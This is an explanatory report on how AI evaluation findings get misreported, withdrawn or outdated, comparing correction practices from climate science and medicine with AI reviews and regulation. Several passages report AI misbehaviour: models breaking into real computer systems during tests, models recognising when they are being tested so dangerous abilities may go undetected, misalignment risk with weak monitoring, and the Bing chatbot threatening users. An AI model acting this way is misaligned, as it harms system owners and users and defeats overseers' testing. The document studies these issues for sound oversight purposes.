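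Audit Cards are for longer reports, such as an outside group's assessment of a new model. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators explain who they are, what they tested and how, what access they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators should also give readers a way to request corrections and state what would make the result obsolete. The lease study, for example, could have included a statement that its finding would become obsolete when the developer replaced model X.

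Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 from 0 to 2 on how fully they covered each topic. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were selected and paid. These scores measure disclosure, so a badly run evaluation could still score well if it was fully described.

### Whether a test supports the claim

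A fully documented test can still measure the wrong thing. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) describes a review of 445 benchmarks by 42 researchers. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that their creators had not clearly defined. Only 16 percent of the studies used statistical methods to compare models. Without these methods, a reader can't tell whether one model's higher score reflects a real difference or chance.

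One example in the announcement is a logic puzzle that requires the answer in a complicated format. A model can solve the puzzle but receive no credit because it got the format wrong. The reviewers made eight recommendations to benchmark designers, including that they define precisely what they are measuring and look closely at why models fail. Reading the failed answers could also have revealed the faulty scoring program in the lease example before publication.

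Stanford HAI offers officials a way to check how far a claim goes beyond its test. Its worked example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which even experts with doctorates average about 65 percent. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence about specialist science in general, because the test leaves out fields such as engineering and has no open-ended questions. It is little evidence that a model has general graduate-level reasoning.

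The brief lists five questions about a test: whether it covers the relevant cases, whether it agrees with an established measure, whether it captures the intended concept, whether it holds in other settings, and what happens when people act on the result. It also recommends that, before AI is used in areas such as health care, governments require developers to state which claims their tests are meant to support. The questions are sensible, but nobody seems to have tested whether officials who ask them make better judgements.

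The four groups agree on a lot, but they are not independent. Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, co-wrote the brief and the papers on both kinds of card, and Jan Batzner worked on both the benchmark review and Evaluation Cards.

Even a valid benchmark becomes less useful over time. According to a model in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the limit of what the best AI models can do. Once every leading AI model passes 99 of the 100 leases, the scores are still correct, but testers can no longer use them to tell which model is better or how far any model's abilities extend beyond the test.

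### Getting corrections to readers

The simplest way to correct a finding published online is to version the page, keeping the old text and stating what has changed. When Anthropic revised its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions, with an appendix explaining the differences. Anyone who had cited the first review could check whether the point they cited still held.

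Correcting a finding on a web page works only if the owners update the whole page and readers return to it. METR's results page still showed an old time horizon for GPT-5 seven months after METR revised the estimate.

Publishers can record a journal article's retraction in machine-readable form. Reference managers can then warn users about a paper they saved years ago, and journals can check the reference list of each new manuscript for retracted papers. Several such tools already existed when Schneider, Woods and colleagues (2021) set out a plan to improve them in *Recommendations from the Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science*. They had consulted 70 people from across research and publishing.

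Their project, RISRS, made four recommendations. Publishers and databases should share consistent and timely information about retractions, and agree on categories for the reasons. Journals and institutions should coordinate investigations so that decisions are fair and prompt. Authors and editors should learn how corrections work. Consistent information matters most for readers, because a tool that warns them about retractions can miss one if the database it relies on has no record of it.

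Schneider and colleagues give a medical example of a retracted finding that kept spreading. In 2009 The Lancet retracted a fraudulent trial that had supported combining two blood pressure drugs. A 2014 review by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, used the trial's data without mentioning the retraction, and British and Australian clinical guidelines then drew on that review. Someone who checked only the guidelines' references would have found the review but not the retracted trial. One tool therefore searches three levels of references, an approach that would also suit governments that cite other governments.

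Schneider and colleagues say the existing tools only partly help. Their recommendations also leave out preprints, so they would not have covered the MIT student's laboratory study.

Publishers could also write to everyone who has cited a retracted work. For the laboratory study, that would have included the European Central Bank, whose speech still cited the paper more than a year later. Databases that link government documents to research could supply many of the names. Such alerts would be cheap, but there seems to be no published test of whether they lead to changes in policy documents. They would also miss officials who used the finding without citing it.

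### Outside review of company reports

Public checklists are of limited use when a company keeps the evidence secret, as Anthropic did with most of the software flaws that Mythos Preview found. An outside reviewer can sometimes examine that kind of evidence. METR has done this for several of Anthropic's reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk had probably been low in July. But they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples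 missing from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

A headline such as "Independent experts agree Anthropic's AI is low-risk" would be accurate but leave out nearly all of this. The conclusion also dates quickly, because an argument based on a model's limited abilities gets weaker with each more capable model. The review appeared three months after the date Anthropic's report covered.

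Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to remove passages or block publication. It did neither, and its feedback did not change their conclusions, but readers have to rely on METR's account for this.

METR had much better access for its next review, published in November, which covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could state its main conclusions freely. It also produced a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence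 that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore saw less of the evidence than they had in October, although METR's judgement was better informed.

Some evidence suggests that outside review improves what companies publish. Anthropic's report and the review both went through several revisions during METR's 2025 assessment. In May 2026, METR published a review that found that an earlier section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It also published an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's changes.

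Preparing for a review can also expose mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. While collecting records to share with METR the next month, staff found records that their first search had missed, including some of a fourth incident. The company reported the new total in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), after a search of about 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

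METR has also tried reviewing several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states near the top that the assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March. Those dates make it much harder to mistake an old assessment for a current one.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science does not yet support talk of "auditing" AI companies. An auditor needs a clear claim and an agreed way to test it, and companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra's doubts deserve attention because she works at METR, which would be an obvious candidate to carry out such audits.

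### Which remedy fits which error

The table applies each remedy to the three ways a finding can go wrong.

| Remedy | Withdrawn finding | Misreported finding | Superseded finding | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERSIO-AI checklist | Little help, since a fraud can invent the details | Helps if the details reach the abstract | Helps if authors include the test date | Proposal only |
| FrontierLag website | No help | Shows which model the study tested | Shows how far behind that model was | In operation, effect on readers unknown |
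| Evaluation Cards | May reveal a score that other testers could not match | Show the exact test behind a score | Help if someone marks the model or benchmark as superseded | In operation, effect on readers unknown |
| Audit Cards | Give critics a route for reporting errors | State the limits of the work | State when the result will lapse | Proposal only |
| Checks on what a benchmark measures | Can catch scoring errors before publication | Expose claims that go beyond the test | Little help | Advice, effect untested |
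| Versioned pages | Show the withdrawal to readers who return | Little help | Help if the authors add newer results | In use at METR, which has missed updates |
| Retraction notices and alerts | Most direct remedy for journal articles | No help, as there is nothing to retract | No help | Notices in use but patchy, wider alerts untested |
| Outside review of companies | Can find errors before or after publication | Can correct a company's own overstatement | Helps only if reviewers repeat it | Some companies' reports have changed |

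Deliberate fraud is the hardest problem to prevent with better reporting. The MIT student could have named a model version and a test date for an experiment that seems never to have happened, and only someone who asked the company or examined the raw data could have caught him. The 95 percent claim would have been easier to stop. If NANDA had printed the number of organisations behind each bar of its chart, reporters could have seen that only a handful had tried a custom tool.

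The studies of health press releases provide the best evidence that accurate reporting at the source helps. A journal could test whether the same is true for AI by asking a random half of its authors to put the model's name and the month of the test in the first sentence of the abstract. It could then compare how news stories and policy documents describe the two sets of papers.

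## How governments and scientific assessments keep their evidence current

Checklists and correction notices apply to one paper at a time, but officials often rely on assessments that summarise thousands of papers. A mistake in an assessment carries the authority of everyone who worked on it, and even an accurate statement can become outdated before the next edition. Climate science and medicine have struggled with both problems for longer than AI policy has.

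### A wrong date for the Himalayan glaciers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a UN body that assesses climate research for governments. In 2007 it reported a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Few people noticed anything wrong until November 2009, when a researcher named Cogley looked up the claim's original sources. MIT Technology Review's *Climate change authority admits mistake* (2010) reports that he found a New Scientist news story about an unpublished study, and an article estimating that the glaciers could shrink to a fifth of their area by 2350.

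The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. Its report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), shows that reviewers had nearly caught the mistake. One had pointed out that the draft said in one sentence that the glaciers would disappear by 2035, and in the next that they would still cover 100,000 square kilometres that year. The IPCC authors left the text unchanged and wrote in their log, "Missed to clarify this one". Another reviewer mentioned research suggesting that some large glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing, and the authors replied that they could not obtain it.

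India's government also objected, calling a statement in the draft summary for policymakers "very drastic" and asking the writing team to give a reference or delete it. The team cut that part of the summary, but the 2035 date remained in a chapter of a 938-page volume and in its technical summary, which fewer officials read.

The IPCC handled the discovery badly. On 20 January 2010, its leaders issued a statement (IPCC 2010) admitting that one paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" of when the glaciers would disappear, and regretting the "poor application" of the panel's procedures. The InterAcademy Council's reviewers noted that the leaders issued it more than a month after the error was widely known, without saying whether there had been an error or whether a correction would follow. IPCC leaders blamed a vacant communications post and the disbanding of the groups that wrote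 the assessment.

The reviewers thought the assessment process had worked well overall. They wanted its editors to make authors answer critical comments and authors to flag sources that had not been peer reviewed. Flagging these sources is even more important in an AI assessment, because so much of the evidence comes from preprints and company reports.

### The IPCC's error protocol

The IPCC's leaders were already discussing a procedure for errors in May 2010, before the outside review reported, according to a meeting paper, IPCC (2010). Governments adopted it a year later. For a mistake in a chapter, the amended version, IPCC (2013), works like this:

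1. Anyone who thinks they have found an error tells the IPCC's secretariat. The secretariat logs the claim and sends it to the current co-chairs of the working group responsible.
2. The co-chairs and their bureau, a group of senior members, decide whether to act. If they all agree not to, the secretariat informs the person and closes the case.
3. Otherwise, the co-chairs consult the chapter's lead authors. If the authors accept that there is an error, they write a correction, with outside experts if necessary, and the bureau approves it.
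4. If the authors disagree, they explain why in writing, and a small review group considers the case. If that fails to settle it, the IPCC's chair appoints at least three experts who had no leading role in the old assessment or the current one.
5. If the two sides still can't agree, the IPCC publishes a "contested erratum" describing the claim and leaves the question to a later reassessment.

Before posting any correction, the co-chairs also have to check whether it affects the summaries, which are all that most policymakers read. Corrections to a summary need approval from governments too, or from a committee acting for them.

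The procedure is thorough but slow. In a disputed case, the IPCC has two months to appoint the first group and two more to hear from it, then the same again for the second group, so up to eight months can pass before anyone drafts a correction. Even an easy case can involve many people. In March 2024 the IPCC's secretary, Mokssit (2024), wrote to governments about deleting the word "including" from a summary they had approved a year earlier, because the word wrongly implied that Indigenous Peoples were part of civil society. He gave them two weeks to object.

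The IPCC keeps correcting a report after work on the next one has begun. Its *Errata & Citations* page includes a set of corrections, dated 7 October 2025, to the 2021 report. No one seems to have published an evaluation of whether its correction protocol catches more errors than informal complaints would, or whether readers notice the corrections.

The protocol deliberately covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had, which is its biggest limitation for AI. A fact sheet, IPCC (2024), repeats that nobody can use it to add later research. That is reasonable for an assessment with a fixed cut-off date, since authors would otherwise never finish. But an AI body that copied the protocol could correct a misreported finding but not mark a superseded one. If it had accurately reported that model X failed 60 of the 100 leases, the statement would stay unchanged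 after model Y passed 90.

### Living reviews in medicine

To keep evidence current, medical researchers write living reviews, which are summaries of evidence that they update on a schedule or whenever important new results appear. Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review*, describe how they run one on whether e-cigarettes help people stop smoking.

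The reviewers search for new studies on the first working day of each month and screen the results within a week. If they find nothing, they say so. If they find a study that leaves the conclusions unchanged, they list it and extract its data. They start a full update if new evidence would change a conclusion or how certain it is, or if it covers something new that matters to decision-makers, such as the first trial in pregnancy. They aim to publish the update within three months, and they have rules for halting it if an even more important study appears while they are writing.

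Manufacturers keep replacing e-cigarettes with newer versions, as developers do with AI models. Early trials tested devices that were already outdated, so the reviewers treated the trials as less direct evidence about current products and lowered their certainty ratings. An AI review could do the same with tests of old models. It could keep the first lease study without calling it wrong, and rate it as weak evidence about what today's models can do.

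Most living reviews are not kept as current as this one. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined 25 of them from Cochrane, the organisation whose review had relied on the retracted blood pressure trial. The 16 reviews of treatment or prevention that were still meant to be kept up to date in June 2023 were missing 119 relevant trials, about as many as they had taken into account. Review authors blamed lost funding, editorial delays and fading enthusiasm after the emergency. Some said their conclusions were still right, but the website gave them no way to tell readers so.

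The criticism is credible partly because two of the three researchers had helped develop Cochrane's guidance on living reviews. It also matters to anyone planning an AI version, because a page labelled "living" that nobody has updated for a year may mislead people more than an ordinary report with a date on the cover.

The best figures on the time needed to keep a review current come from *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews* (Millard, Synnot and colleagues, 2019), which followed six pilot teams and found that authors spent between five minutes and 32 hours a month on a review. The busiest screened about 300 papers a month. Gringras and Salahshoor's search for AI studies found 112,303 candidates in 52 months, or more than 2,000 a month. A living review of everything AI can do would therefore be impractical, but one on a narrow question, such as whether AI helps novices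 in a biology laboratory, might need only a few hours a month.

Health guidelines can also be "living", meaning that they are updated as new evidence appears. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) tracked 1,182 recommendations from NICE, the body that advises England's health service. *Living methods for living guidelines* (White, Turner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Australian guideline writers searched for new evidence even more often.

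| Project | Searches | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Cochrane COVID-19 reviews | Typically about seven months apart | 13 of 25 never updated, 8 updated once |
| Cochrane e-cigarette review | Monthly | Three full updates in two years |
| NICE COVID-19 guidelines | Weekly | Published 29 days after the decision to update, on average |
| Australian COVID-19 guidelines | Daily | More than 130 in about three years |

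There is decent evidence that updating changes conclusions. Of the 12 Cochrane COVID-19 reviews that were updated, six reported that their conclusions had changed, two reported that they had not, and four did not report either way. The NICE figures are harder to interpret, because McFarlane and colleagues count new evidence reviews as "major" updates even when the advice stayed the same. But the figures do show that some advice goes out of date much faster than the rest. Recommendations on drugs lasted a median of 335 days, compared with 739 days for all recommendations.

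It is less clear that living guidelines change what people do. In *Is it possible to make 'living' guidelines?*, Wiles, Hibbert and colleagues (2024) surveyed users of Australia's stroke guidelines, and 69 percent of respondents said they trusted the living version more than the old one. But only 1 percent of the people on the mailing list answered, and they were probably the most interested. Visits also rose a lot, but they had already jumped fourfold when a new edition came out in 2017, before the living pilot began. The researchers did not measure whether patients did better.

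Updating everything constantly would also waste effort. In *How frequently should "living" guidelines be updated?*, members of the stroke group rated their own topics, choosing monthly searches in only 5 percent of ratings and yearly searches most often. An AI assessment could check hacking ability every month and slower-moving questions, such as effects on employment, once or twice a year.

### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

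The *International AI Safety Report* is AI's closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment. Its first edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, with two shorter "key updates" in between. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers, who only comment on drafts, and the writers decide what to publish. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, often in meetings that run all night. The AI report avoids that delay, but no government has formally accepted its text.

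For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, so it was at least two months old at release. They wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the report, was a little over an hour at an 80 percent success rate. An official who looks up the half-hour figure in December 2026 will be reading about models that are at least a year old.

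The new edition helps readers replace old beliefs by opening with a list of what has changed since the last edition. For example, it gives the half-hour figure alongside the earlier one, "under 10 minutes", which is the kind of replacement Johnson and Seifert recommend. But Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the scope, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, so readers of the series still have only the January 2025 statements on those subjects.

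The writers mostly state their confidence in ordinary words. They call it "plausible" that progress by 2030 could slow, continue or accelerate dramatically, and they set out four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Where experts disagree, the writers describe each position. For instance, some economists expect new jobs to make up for those lost, while others expect employment and wages to fall significantly.

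The IPCC defines some of its terms for confidence and likelihood numerically. In its 2007 assessment, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being right, and "very likely" meant a probability above 90 percent. An InterAcademy Council review found that the IPCC's three working groups used these scales differently, so numerical definitions alone don't ensure consistency. But they let readers check later how often "very likely" statements came true, which isn't possible with an undefined term like "plausible".

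British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, and the British minister announced that a summit in India would showcase it. These actions show official support, but there seems to be no study of how many officials read it or what they learned.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader remit. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 with 40 members and asked for a summary report every year to inform a global meeting of governments. Each new report lets the panel replace outdated statements, but to correct a wrong number between reports, it would need something like the IPCC's protocol, preferably with shorter deadlines.

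In a 2025 position paper, Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who also helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, argued that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, should lead efforts to form scientific consensus on AI policy. He argued that existing bodies collect evidence but do not establish what researchers agree on, and he proposed starting with pilots that borrow from the IPCC. A short statement endorsed by thousands of specialists would be harder to dismiss than one company's blog post. It would also be harder to withdraw, so it should carry an expiry date. Critics of any statement would be quick to point out that technology companies employ many of the researchers who publish at the conference.

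### Government evaluators

Government testers can publish findings much faster than scientific assessments can. The UK AI Security Institute reported on Claude Mythos Preview within weeks of the model's announcement, and a month later it had results for a stronger version. It has also revised its earlier estimate of how quickly AI hacking ability is doubling. But the institute published the later results under a new title, so someone who had saved the original April page could easily have missed them.

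Its readers include the governor of the Bank of England and the European Systemic Risk Board. But the board's warning left out the caveat about undefended networks, so even a fast and careful evaluator can't guarantee that later documents will repeat its caveats.

The institute also provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*. This is a sensible use of its expertise, but an official who finds the same claim in the report and in the institute's own work should not assume that two unconnected groups reached it.

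The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. It has published evaluations of individual models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. Readers can't easily mistake a report on one named model for a judgment about AI in general. But the report goes out of date as soon as the developer releases a successor, and readers then have to find out for themselves whether anyone has tested the new model.

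### How much evidence to wait for

Even current evidence may be thin, and researchers disagree about what governments should do when it is. In a 2024 article, Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks behind it "should meet a high evidentiary standard". Their best argument is that a demanding rule against a danger that turns out to be small is expensive, hard to repeal and likely to draw attention away from better-documented harms. They would not want to base such a rule on evidence like the early claims about AI and biological weapons, which included no comparison with a search engine.

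In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that the evidence is missing partly because companies don't disclose it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Outsiders could have waited years without learning more, because Microsoft held the facts and had no reason to release them. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document and disclose. They argue that postponing those rules for lack of evidence would keep the evidence from ever appearing.

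They add that a clean record is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth.

Some of their other arguments are weaker. They compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, which shows that such calls can be dishonest but not that these are. They also object that the 2024 article did not list company ties for five of its 17 authors. Those ties should have been disclosed, and the article now carries a note that several authors have unlisted affiliations, but the omission doesn't make its argument wrong.

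The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. In a 2025 follow-up article in Science, Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy should help generate evidence as well as respond to it, for example through more disclosure by companies and protection for outside researchers. Bommasani and Casper were both in the writing group for the 2026 safety report. The two sides still disagree about costly restrictions on what companies may build or release. Casper and colleagues have the better case on a duty to publish test results, since it would cost companies little, be easy to repeal, and waiting gains nothing. The higher standard of evidence is easier to defend for a ban, though a government that applies it to every danger will sometimes act too late.

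### Rules that expect to be revised

Lawmakers can also write rules on the assumption that the evidence will change. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to reconsider its lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year and to review the whole law every four years. Under the Act, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations have extra duties, including testing and reporting serious incidents, and the Commission can change that threshold as the technology develops.

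AI capabilities can change a lot in the four years between reviews. When the EU adopted the AI Act, no AI model could solve any of the expert-level hacking puzzles that Mythos Preview mostly solved in April 2026. The power to change a threshold between reviews, if someone uses it, is probably more useful than the reviews.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, which keeps the reports current with new models in a way that a fixed schedule can't. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days and review their safety frameworks at least once a year. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

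Many companies' own frameworks go further by requiring stronger safeguards for models whose test results cross a certain threshold. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These rules depend on reliable tests, but Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which could let a dangerous ability go undetected. Repeating a test that a model can recognise does not help much.

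These rules are all too new for anyone to have shown that they keep policy closer to the evidence. The case for them rests on reasoning and on analogy with fields like medicine, where researchers have at least measured how often and how quickly updates happen.

The newest commitment is the least defined. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors could be hired a month before those standards are set. Cotra had already warned that an audit needs a clear claim and an agreed way to test it.
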